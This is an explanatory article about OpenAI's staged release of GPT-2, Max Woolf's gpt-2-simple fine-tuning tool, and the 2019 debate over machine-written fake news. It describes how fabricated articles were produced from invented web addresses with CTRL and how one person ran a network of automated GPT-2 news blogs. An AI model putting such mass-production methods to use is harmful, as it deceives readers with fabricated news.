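# Max Woolf on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and access to open models

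## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

On February 14, 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI had built it in four sizes but published only the smallest that day, because it feared people would use the others to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released the larger versions in May, August and November. Staged release means publishing a model's smaller versions first and watching for misuse before publishing each larger one.

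Max Woolf, a data scientist who blogs as minimaxir, built software on the versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI published. He was already writing text generators for people with little background in the field. KDnuggets' *Generating Text with RNNs in 4 Lines of Code* (2018) presented one of them, textgenrnn, to newcomers who wanted to train a generator on their own texts without building one from scratch. Textgenrnn used a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text in order and, in its basic form, predicts one character at a time. In 2019 Woolf wrote a similar package for GPT-2, gpt-2-simple, and wrote about the fear of fake news behind OpenAI's decision to release the model in stages.

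### How GPT-2 works

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this to build a sentence or a page. The model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's researchers explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that they wanted pages some human had found worth reading, so they collected links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users.

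The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. The file that holds these numbers is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen texts so that it imitates them. An open model is one whose weights the public can download, rather than one that people can use only through its owner's service. OpenAI could release a larger version later, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

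GPT-2's design was close to that of its predecessor, and most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. Its output struck people because it could stay coherent for a page. OpenAI also reported that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It gave a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. People outside OpenAI who wanted to judge the danger in February had to rely on a paper, some samples and a much smaller model.

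### The four releases

The February announcement gave no release schedule. OpenAI released the smallest model with code for generating text from it, withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It first used the phrase "staged release" in a May update. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, says that OpenAI chose a staged release from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) instead describes the May update as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which fits the February announcement better.

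| 2019 | Model released | Released with it | Models still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Technical paper, code for generating text | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple method for detecting GPT-2's output | 774M, 1.5B |
| August | 774M | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse | 1.5B |
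| November | 1.5B | A stronger detection model, updated report | None |

The model sizes have different labels in early coverage. OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117M and 345M, but later noted beside the published code that its original parameter counts had been wrong. So 117M and 124M are the same model, as are 345M and 355M. The third size appears as 762M in the May update and as 774M from August, and the largest is also called 1558M. The largest model available to the public was 8% of that size in February, a little under a quarter in May and half in August.

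In February a few journalists had access to the full model before the announcement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In May OpenAI began sharing the two unreleased sizes with partners in AI and security research, and in August it named four partner institutions. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods can still detect the model's output after fine-tuning.

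Under the standard terms, as Solaiman and colleagues summarize them, these partners could use the model only for approved internal research and could not pass it on or use it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that the method would not scale easily to many partners.

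In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M version gave it reason to change the plan, and neither did. By November other groups had released larger language models, which left much less practical reason to withhold this one. OpenAI said it had kept to the sequence anyway so that developers of later models could learn from one complete staged release, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

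### OpenAI's reasons

The February announcement named four misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a good text generator would make it cheap enough to do at a far larger scale.

OpenAI admitted in the same post that some researchers were technically able to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It therefore claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organizations could do so at first, and would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI's later steps make sense because this argument depends on how people use the extra time. It released sample outputs in May to help others build detectors, and it formed partnerships to measure risks that were mostly conjecture in February.

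OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. It had written in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and it presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, but there had been little such debate in machine learning. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

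In its May update, OpenAI explained its decision to release the 355M model. It judged the model's misuse risk to be higher than that of the 124M model but substantially lower than that of the full model. It also thought that many others could by then train a similarly capable model, so withholding this one would have little benefit. Other factors included how easily various users could get coherent text from each model size, demand for beneficial uses, and expert advice. OpenAI published no thresholds or relative weights for these factors, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but could not have used it to predict the decision.

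### The public argument

One day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made one of the more careful attempts to argue for release. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of copying the model. The previous GPT had taken 8 graphics processors one month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so Howard assumed it would take 80 processors a month. A rented server with 8 processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy 8 processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000.

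On these figures, withholding the model would keep it from small organizations and hobbyists but not from a foreign government that wanted to swing an election, which Howard thought the most likely serious abuser. Defending against such a campaign would require many people to have the same tools, and people who could not try the model would have a poor idea of what it could do. Howard still valued the months of warning, comparing an unannounced release to publishing a software flaw before anyone has had a chance to fix it. Howard's answer on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

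Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, had no such doubts. Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. It argues that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas public awareness does protect people from deception. Zhang credited this awareness for the modest harm that Photoshop has done in thirty years of wide use, and concluded that the public should become as familiar as possible with fake text. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, pointing out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

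The Photoshop argument supports publicity more clearly than it supports publishing weights, since the announcement alone had already put GPT-2 in the newspapers. Zhang replied that few people outside the field read a laboratory's blog, while things that artists and hobbyists make with open code reach a much wider audience. The essay also defended openness because researchers can check work they can download and build on it faster. Zhang still accepted a short delay for an especially risky deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

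The Gradient ran a reply by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, titled *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). It focuses on astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. The weaknesses that Zhang found matter much less there, because a two-sentence comment under a news story is too short for a contradiction like the one about horns. Fake comments to the US telecommunications regulator in the net neutrality dispute had been detectable because they repeated nearly the same wording, and a model like GPT-2 could vary the wording at almost no cost.

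Zelikman did not think awareness would help much either. Readers who learn to distrust photographs can still rely on what people tell them, but if they distrust written text, they have little left to rely on online. Each remedy Zelikman considered would sacrifice something people like about the internet. Checking every user's identity would end anonymity, and trusting only a circle of acquaintances would reinforce echo chambers. Zelikman expected a copy of GPT-2 to be online within months whatever OpenAI did, and granted that rich corporations and governments could build their own. The essay's stronger argument is therefore that researchers should debate their rules for publication over a model with limited stakes, before one with high stakes arrives.

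These writers disagreed more about who would abuse GPT-2 than about what it could do. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, and concluded that staged release mainly affects the lower two. Howard worried most about the top tier, which a delay of a few months would barely hinder. OpenAI's case is stronger if most of the harm would come from spammers and trolls, who would download a model but never train one.

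Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's conduct more than its reasoning. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, called the affair a fear-mongering publicity tactic. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, that journalists had seen the large model under embargo while no researcher Gardner knew of had. EFF made the same complaint and asked OpenAI to give academics full access. It also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw until the vendor has repaired it and then publishes. No vendor can repair fake news, and in February OpenAI had offered no date or plan for publishing the rest. The May update gave the order of release but still no dates.

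The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but a laboratory that was sincerely worried and hoped to start a debate about publication would have wanted it too. Opinion divided partly by profession. Looking back on the year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that many machine-learning researchers saw the release as deliberate hype, while people in AI policy were largely positive about it, even though they did not think this model especially risky.

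By August, the views MIT Technology Review gathered had softened somewhat. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its own model, Grover, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them itself.

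The precedent did last. Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's report, listed gradual release as a standard option in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), gave GPT-2 as an example, and noted that some still recommended it. In a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark ruefully compared the decision to a trade in which the investor is right about the market's direction but wrong about the date. Willison added that by then, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20.

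## How Woolf's fine-tuning tool followed each release

OpenAI's February release came without code for fine-tuning. Gwern Branwen, in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), an account of teaching the model to write verse, recalls that OpenAI declined to provide any when people asked. Neil Shepperd, a programmer outside the company, wrote some and published it in a fork of OpenAI's code, a public copy that can be changed independently. The open-source index ecosyste.ms dates the fork to March 3, 2019, seventeen days after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

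Shepperd's version suited people who could install machine-learning libraries and work from a command line. Soon afterwards a notebook appeared that ran it on Google Colaboratory, a free service that lends users a server with a graphics processor (GPU). A notebook is a web page of short blocks of code that the reader runs one at a time. More experiments followed. Branwen trained the model on poetry, and the researcher Janelle Shane had it write biographies for Dungeons and Dragons characters. Woolf waited for someone to make the process as simple as textgenrnn had made it for older networks, and wrote gpt-2-simple when nobody did.

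The package mostly combines existing code. In the README on GitHub's *gpt-2-simple* page, Woolf credits OpenAI's code for managing the models, Shepperd's for fine-tuning and textgenrnn for handling the output. Woolf wrapped this code in a few Python functions with sensible default settings and wrote a Colaboratory notebook that calls them in order. SourcePulse's *gpt-2-simple by minimaxir* counts about 3,400 GitHub stars for the project, and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* recorded 2,066 downloads in one month of 2025, almost four years after the last release.

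### One run of the notebook

The user opens a copy of the notebook and runs the first block, which installs the package. The next step downloads a model, by default the 124M version, which is about 500 megabytes. The user then uploads a plain text file, such as a collection of Shakespeare's plays, types its name into the notebook and starts the fine-tuning. Woolf set the default at 1,000 training steps, which took about 45 minutes and was enough for the new style to show. During training, the program regularly prints the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. Woolf advised users to stop when the average loss no longer fell.

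In a saved November 2022 run of Woolf's notebook, a user fine-tuned the model on a 100,058-token diary by someone close to Vincent van Gogh's family. After ten steps the loss was 3.42, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3%. By step 800 the loss was 0.05, or a probability of about 95%. The package reads 1,024 tokens at each step, so by then it had gone through the diary about eight times, and the model had memorized much of it. The 800 steps took about 31 minutes.

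Once training ends, the user can generate new text, with or without supplying the opening words. The owner of the diary typed "When I reflect upon Vincent's legacy, I" and got five continuations in the diarist's anxious, affectionate voice. The model still drew on its earlier training on web pages. A sample from partway through fine-tuning mentioned the death of the actor Macaulay Culkin and a grave in a churchyard.

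One request can produce at most 1,024 tokens, or three to four paragraphs. Users can raise the temperature, a setting for randomness, to get stranger text. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Woolf set the default to 0.7 and recommended values between 0.7 and 1. The notebook can produce up to 20 texts at a time and save hundreds to a file for the user to sort through. Woolf warned that even a properly trained model would not write well every time, noting that one of OpenAI's showcase texts had taken 25 tries.

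Short texts such as jokes or headlines required an extra step. GPT-2 keeps writing until it reaches the requested length, and after fine-tuning on one long file it has no way to detect where one document in that file ends and the next begins, so it would run the texts together and cut off the last one. Woolf solved this by putting one marker before every text in the training file and another after it, which the model learns to produce too. To generate a headline, the program supplies the start marker, lets the model write, and discards everything from the first end marker onward. If the user uploads a spreadsheet with one text per row, gpt-2-simple adds the markers automatically.

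Woolf demonstrated this with 16,000 popular titles from the first three months of 2019 on AskReddit, a forum where people post questions. The file was only 1.3 megabytes, and some of the generated titles were very close to real ones. Woolf recommended training for less time or on more data, and told users to check that their output was original.

Woolf wrote a companion program, gpt-2-cloud-run, for putting fine-tuned models online. It runs the model on a Google service that charges only for the computing time each request uses, so a hobbyist does not have to rent a GPU around the clock in case a page goes viral. Woolf used it for two generators, one for Reddit titles and one for Magic: The Gathering cards.

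### What users could do with each model size

With gpt-2-simple, people could reliably fine-tune only the two smaller versions of GPT-2 in the free notebook. They could generate text with the 774M and 1.5B versions but could not fine-tune them there.

The reason was memory, and the amount needed can be roughly estimated from how models are generally trained. To generate text, a GPU has to hold the model's weights, which take 4 bytes per parameter. To train the model, it also has to hold a gradient for every parameter, a 4-byte number that indicates which way to adjust the parameter and how strongly. Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into adjustments), keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take 8 more bytes. Ordinary training therefore needs about 16 bytes per parameter.

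| Model | Weights alone (estimate) | Training with Adam (estimate) | In Woolf's free notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0.5GB | 2GB | Fine-tune and generate |
| 355M | 1.4GB | 5.7GB | Fine-tune, with gradient checkpointing, and generate |
| 774M | 3.1GB | 12.4GB | Generate only |
| 1.5B | 6.2GB | 25GB | Generate only, and not on every GPU |

Colaboratory assigned GPUs more or less at random, with between 12 and 16GB of memory. By this estimate 355M should have fitted easily, but the estimate leaves out the intermediate results of the calculation. GPT-2 processes text through a stack of layers, each of which compares every token with the tokens before it. For a full window of 1,024 tokens, the 355M model fills 16 tables of about a million numbers in each of its 24 layers. One set of these tables for the whole model takes 1.6GB, and ordinary training keeps several sets for when it works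 backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients.

Gradient checkpointing reduces this load. The program keeps the intermediate results at only a few layers, called checkpoints, and discards the rest. When the backward pass needs the missing results, the program recalculates them from the nearest checkpoint below. Training takes longer because much of the forward calculation happens twice, but the GPU never has to hold all the results at once. Shepperd added the technique to the fork using code that OpenAI had published, and placed a single checkpoint at layer 10, a choice described as poor in the fork's README. Even so, in a 24-layer model, the GPU would hold the results of about 14 layers at a time.

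The first versions of gpt-2-simple worked only with 124M. PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, still hosts one of them. When OpenAI released 355M in May, Woolf wrote on the technology forum Hacker News that the new model pushed the limits of conventional GPUs and that fine-tuning it without running out of memory required Shepperd's alternative method. Woolf was then building that method into gpt-2-simple. The security company Safety CLI keeps a copy of the release notes, in which Woolf thanks Shepperd for the checkpointing code.

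Woolf was eager to test 355M after seeing what 124M could do with Hacker News headlines, but at first glance saw no clear improvement in the writing. The larger model also looked slightly too demanding for the cheap web service Woolf was planning. Later that year, Woolf still recommended 124M to most users as the best balance of speed, size and creativity, and suggested 355M for those with more than 10 megabytes of training text.

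OpenAI released the 774M model in August. Woolf reported that even with checkpointing, it ran out of memory on the server GPUs of the day, so he programmed gpt-2-simple to block fine-tuning of it. According to the notes on Safety CLI's *gpt-2-simple* page, the option will be restored if someone finds a way that is not "super-painful". The same update let users generate text from the model as OpenAI had trained it.

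Woolf lifted the block after some users succeeded in fine-tuning both 774M and 1.5B. SourceForge (2019) dates the last version before this change to December 1, 2019. After the change, the README stated that fine-tuning 774M might work if Colaboratory happened to assign a P100, the strongest GPU it offered. The notebook's text, which Woolf last updated in October 2021, still states that users cannot fine-tune either of the two largest models there.

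familiarcycle's *Adventures in GPT-2 fine-tuning* (2020) describes training 355M on one person's tweets with Woolf's notebook as "a smooth process". The blogger then used a trick to obtain a P100 GPU and trained 774M on about 5 megabytes of podcast transcripts. The 1.5B model would not start on the same GPU, even after the blogger changed gpt-2-simple to read only 256 tokens at a time. A later attempt ran at 48 steps an hour on the server's ordinary processor, though the blogger at first thought it was using a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, which gpt-2-simple did not support. At that speed, Woolf's default of 1,000 steps would have taken about 21 hours.

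More experienced programmers found ways around the limit. Before OpenAI released 1.5B, another fork on GitHub, *Train GPT-2*, supported 774M by replacing Adam with an optimizer that needs less memory. Branwen and Shawn Presser fine-tuned 1.5B on a group of TPUs that a Google research program lent them. A programmer with the username kinoc trained it on one high-end graphics card by moving data between the card and the computer's main memory. Shepperd later fine-tuned it on a single card in slightly under 12GB, with a program that automatically chose which results to keep and which to recalculate. Shepperd also advised using a simpler optimizer than Adam. Without Adam's running averages, the estimate for 1.5B falls from 25GB to about 12.5GB, close to what Shepperd reported.

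Woolf eventually replaced gpt-2-simple with a new package, aitextgen, which PyPI's *aitextgen* page says generates text faster and uses less memory. According to aitextgen's *Colaboratory Notebooks*, users of the free service could now also fine-tune 774M, but still not 1.5B, and checkpointing was always on for 355M and 774M.

### Woolf's purpose and the request for disclosure

Woolf said a main reason he wrote both textgenrnn and gpt-2-simple was to let people create fun stories with AI without a strong technical background. The notebook fits that aim because its users don't have to install software at home or buy a GPU, and only have to change a file name.

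Woolf was less happy with how some people presented the results. People were publishing articles, Reddit posts and videos in which they said they had trained an AI with GPT-2 but did not say how. Woolf found this suspicious because OpenAI did not provide a ready-made way to fine-tune the model, so anyone who had really done it must have used somebody's tool. The comedian Keaton Patti had made the genre popular with film scripts that were presented as a bot's work but that Patti wrote.

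Woolf therefore asked everyone who shared text from gpt-2-simple to link to the package or the notebook, while acknowledging that the law did not require it. He wanted the link to give credit and to show readers that they could do the same thing themselves: "It’s a technology that should be transparent, not obfuscated for personal gain." OpenAI similarly recommended, alongside its own code, that people label generated samples as synthetic before sharing them widely, so that readers would not mistake them for human writing. Woolf also objected to people passing off human-written jokes as machine output.

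Neither request could bind anyone who meant to deceive, because Woolf's license allows any use of the software and requires only that copies keep the copyright notice. The plea concerned how users describe their work, and we can't tell from it whether Woolf thought OpenAI should have published the larger models sooner.

### Hardware limits and OpenAI's schedule

Until May, OpenAI's schedule was the main limit on the people Woolf had in mind, since 124M was the only model available. From August, the GPU limited them more. Someone who relied on the free notebook could generate better text after each of the last two releases, but gained no new model to fine-tune unless they happened to be assigned a P100. Publishing 774M therefore added less to what amateurs could do than its size suggests.

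The protection was weak, though, because it depended on skill and money as much as on the model. Some programmers got past the memory limit within months, some of them with a single graphics card. An organized propaganda operation could have hired such people or rented larger machines. Like staged release, then, hardware would mainly have held back abusers with few resources. OpenAI probably achieved even less by withholding its training code, since a volunteer published a fork in under three weeks.

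Fine-tuning also makes a model's size a less reliable guide to what people can do with it. The smaller versions were weaker as general-purpose writers, but most users want one kind of text. Branwen found that the original 124M, given a line of verse, could easily drift into prose, whereas the version trained on poetry kept to verse and sometimes rhymed. This shows that a user could improve a released model considerably without waiting for the next one, though it doesn't show that a fine-tuned 124M could match 1.5B, because Branwen was comparing two versions of the same small model. Fine-tuning also works on extremist writing, which is why one of OpenAI's partners tested it.

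The gap between model sizes was modest by one measure. In the Cornell survey that OpenAI reported in November, people rated the credibility of text from the 355M model, which Woolf's users could already fine-tune, at 6.07 out of 10, and text from the full model at 6.91.

People still had to sort through the output to find good text. In aitextgen's *Helpful Notes*, Woolf estimates that only 5 to 10% of generated text is usable, and adds that a larger model will not necessarily do better, especially with little training data. A hobbyist can enjoy reading a hundred generated headlines to find six funny ones. Someone producing persuasive articles in bulk would have to pay for that reading and so would save less than OpenAI feared, though a spammer who does not care about quality could skip it.

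## Woolf on fake news in September 2019, and how the evidence turned out

Woolf published a tutorial for gpt-2-simple on September 4, 2019, and near its end predicted that GPT-2 would "likely be used more for mass-producing crazy erotica than fake news". The joke was also a forecast about fake news, the danger OpenAI had given as its reason for holding back the larger models. OpenAI had released the 774M-parameter model the month before and was still withholding the 1.5B-parameter model.

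Woolf does not appear to have published an opinion on the February announcement at the time. His Hacker News comment on the May release was about memory and software, not misuse. The tutorial mentions OpenAI's fear of fake news only in passing and lists some "non-nefarious" uses, including TalkToTransformer, Adam King's website where anyone could try the 774M model, and TabNine, which suggested the next piece of a programmer's code. On September 30, Woolf tested the fear about fake news directly, using another company's model.

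### Fake articles from invented web addresses

The business software company Salesforce had released a language model called CTRL that month. It had 1.6 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest version of GPT-2 then public and slightly more than the version OpenAI was withholding. Salesforce had trained it on about three times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-2, including an open copy of GPT-2's dataset.

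CTRL also gave users more control over the output. A prompt begins with a control code, a word that sets the kind of text to produce, such as "Reviews" for an Amazon review. After the code "Links", the user can type a web address, and CTRL generates text that could appear there. The address of a Washington Post article contains the section, the date and a few words of the headline, and all of these influence the text. Salesforce had shown that small changes to an address changed the article. Woolf wanted to see what CTRL would generate for addresses that did not exist.

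He ran the full model with its default settings (a length of 256 tokens and a temperature of 0), and his only edit was to cut off the end of each text. At temperature 0, the same address should produce the same article every time, so Woolf could not have run one address repeatedly and kept the best result. But he could have tried many addresses, and he did not report how many he tried.

The first was a Washington Post web address containing the words "trump-likes-fortnite". CTRL produced a short report in which Trump watches the video game Fortnite with congressional leaders, with invented quotations from Trump and Congressman Steve Scalise. Woolf called the report very realistic. It repeated itself towards the end, but he thought most casual readers would not be suspicious.

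Woolf then changed "likes" to "despises" and judged that the model adapted very well. The new article opens by calling Fortnite the president's new favorite game, but Trump then loses his enthusiasm, complains that it is not as good as Candy Crush, and refuses to play again. Woolf read the opening as a rhetorical device, and a journalist could have written that reversal on purpose. Still, Trump never despises the game in the article, and he is described as going off topic when he is answering the question.

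The third article, for the technology site The Verge, announced that Apple had filed for bankruptcy. Woolf pointed out two minor errors, about the ownership of the headphone maker Beats and the state where Apple is incorporated. A bigger problem is the supposed motive, which was to avoid paying $128 million in back taxes in a year when Apple made about $55 billion in profit. Many readers of business news would have doubted the story at that point, but people who saw only the headline would not have read that detail.

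For the TechCrunch example, Woolf invented a story that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had proved P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solution it can quickly check. Woolf conceded that this text was less accurate, but thought only specialists could tell that it was inconsistent. Readers don't need mathematics to notice this, however, because the headline credits MIT and the first sentence credits the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Woolf also searched the web for the article's description of a mathematical technique and found no match, which suggests that CTRL had not copied it.

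The last article announced the return of the television series *Firefly*. Woolf found two major errors: it placed an executive at the wrong network, and it quoted someone called Feige without introducing him. Woolf missed that the article scheduled the show's return for 2018, which had already passed. The article also called *Firefly* an instant hit, although Fox canceled it after one season.

The experiment shows that anyone able to run CTRL could produce a passable imitation of a news story by typing one line, but not that readers would believe it. Woolf was the only judge, and he had chosen the topics and knew that every text was fake. He still missed some mistakes while looking for them, which gives some support to his view that casual readers skim past errors.

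Woolf took the danger more seriously here than in the joke. He wrote that fake financial news could cause as much chaos as political news, and he expected criticism for publicizing a potentially dangerous use. The two positions are compatible because the joke was about what most people would do with GPT-2, and a few people can do a lot of harm with a tool that others use for fun. His post gave three arguments relevant to OpenAI's decision: others could build such models anyway, seeing what the models can do helps people recognize fakes, and the real problem is how fake news spreads.

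### Whether others could build the model

Woolf noted that OpenAI's paper described most of the technical decisions behind GPT-2, so others with enough money could build their own version and perhaps improve on it. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August with two senior colleagues. The group explains in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models.

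They rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages linked from Reddit and removing near-duplicates and very short texts. They adapted the training code from Grover, the Allen Institute's fake-news model, and barely changed its settings. On most datasets, the copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was similar to that of OpenAI's model. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. That matches the lower end of Howard's estimate from the day after OpenAI's announcement, but it covers only one training run and no failed attempts.

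The students said they published the weights because many other people could do the same, and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by such models. Their dataset stayed useful for longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes a surge of interest in the dataset after chatbots became popular.

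Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy earlier that year and planned to release it, but decided against it. In *Addendum*, Leahy admits to letting test data mix with the training data and to using metrics without understanding the mathematics behind them. The published samples did not come from the final version of the model. Leahy's case suggests that copying GPT-2 well was harder than it looked, and that debate about publication could persuade someone to hold back. But such restraint works only if nearly everyone exercises it, and the Brown group chose to publish.

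Woolf's argument was therefore strong when he made it, but would have been weaker in February. OpenAI had hoped only to delay copies, and about six months passed before a public copy of the full-size model appeared.

### Whether examples help people recognize fakes

Woolf defended publishing his fake articles by arguing that people need to know what the tools can do to recognize fake news. Janelle Shane, who had trained GPT-2 to write Dungeons and Dragons biographies, made a similar point about Grover in AI Weirdness' *Fun with a fake news generator*. She still found machine-written articles fairly easy to spot, and thought public demonstrations were worthwhile because they show how good the text can get and help researchers build detectors.

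Research with outside readers gives less reason for confidence. For *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested in three experiments whether people find GPT-2's news stories credible and whether the stories change their opinions on foreign policy. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its report on the staged release. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), the researchers gave the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models the first one or two sentences of a story to continue, and recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* concludes that people largely cannot tell the machine's text from a human's, and that their party loyalties affect how credible they find a story.

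In the Cornell survey that OpenAI cited in November, the 774M model's text scored 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, 0.65 points above the 355M model's but only 0.19 below the full model's. By this measure, the 774M model, which OpenAI had released in August, already posed most of the full model's risk. OpenAI said the small difference between the two made it more inclined to release the full model.

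Software did better than people, but OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone. For example, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and acknowledged that people could use the published detector to learn how to evade it.

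Woolf's examples could teach readers to look for repetition and contradictions, but later models produce far fewer of these than the models of 2019 did. The more lasting lesson is that readers can't tell whether a story is true from how fluent it is. Woolf came close to this point when he asked whether readers would recognize one of his articles as fake if a respected source had tweeted it on impulse. Even readers who knew the typical flaws of generated text would have to check where the story came from.

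### Text and distribution

Woolf mainly argued that the real problem with fake news is its distribution. He blamed social networks such as Facebook and Twitter for rewarding it and for failing to punish people who spread it deliberately and repeatedly. The experiments by Kreps and colleagues partly support this. Although readers found the generated stories credible, the stories did little to change their policy views. If one article has so little effect, a propagandist needs to reach many people repeatedly, and the platforms largely control whether that happens.

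However, cheap text makes distribution cheaper too. If one fake article in 10,000 spreads widely, a propagandist who pays human writers $10 an article would spend $100,000 for each success. With a model that writes an article for a tenth of a cent, each success would cost $10 under the same platform rules. Banning repeat offenders also becomes less effective, because they can fill a replacement site with new articles at almost no cost.

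Eric Zelikman had explained in The Gradient in February why the quality of fake news might matter little. Roughly 23% of Americans admitted to having shared fake news, and Zelikman argued that such stories had never needed to be consistent or convincing, only to repeat roughly what the headline said. Shane added that a site trying to climb the search rankings by sheer volume could use nonsense text.

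Surya Dantuluri tried this with a network of automated news blogs. *NotRealNews.net* describes fine-tuning the 124M model on hundreds of thousands of news articles, generating text in free Google Colaboratory notebooks across eight accounts, and hosting the blogs on four Raspberry Pis, which are tiny, cheap computers. Over seven months, the blogs began linking to one another, and the articles reached 12 million impressions on Facebook, Reddit and Hacker News. An impression means that a link or post appeared on someone's screen, so this figure does not measure how many people read or believed the articles.

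Dantuluri interviewed users and learned that many had shared articles because the headline and preview image fit what they already believed. Stories about local politics did especially well in Facebook groups, but hardly anyone read to the end. The text was barely coherent enough to pass as human writing. Dantuluri later had the pages removed from search engines because of safety concerns.

The project supports Woolf's view that distribution matters more than the quality of the text. It also shows that one person with free computing time could produce enough articles to get that distribution, which his argument leaves out. The project is awkward for OpenAI too, because Dantuluri used the model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. Withholding the larger models could not have prevented the project.

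### The prediction and later misuse

In November 2019, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. This fits Woolf's forecast but supports it only weakly, because OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and the public had not yet had access to its full model.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and produced usable propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on these texts, but could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that a determined extremist group could use GPT-2 this way, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

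As for the other half of the joke, some of the first people to try the full model in November did ask it for erotica, and one wondered about dominating the more obscure categories of Amazon e-books. Nobody seems to have counted how much of either kind of text GPT-2 produced, so Woolf's comparison remains plausible but unproven.

In the 2024 essay that Willison quotes, Jack Clark thought that people who forecast AI's risks have a poor record of predicting the scale and severity of the harm, as well as its timing. He considered this a serious problem when governments base policy on such forecasts, because governments rarely give up powers they have gained. He still wanted governments to monitor the effects of AI systematically, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019.

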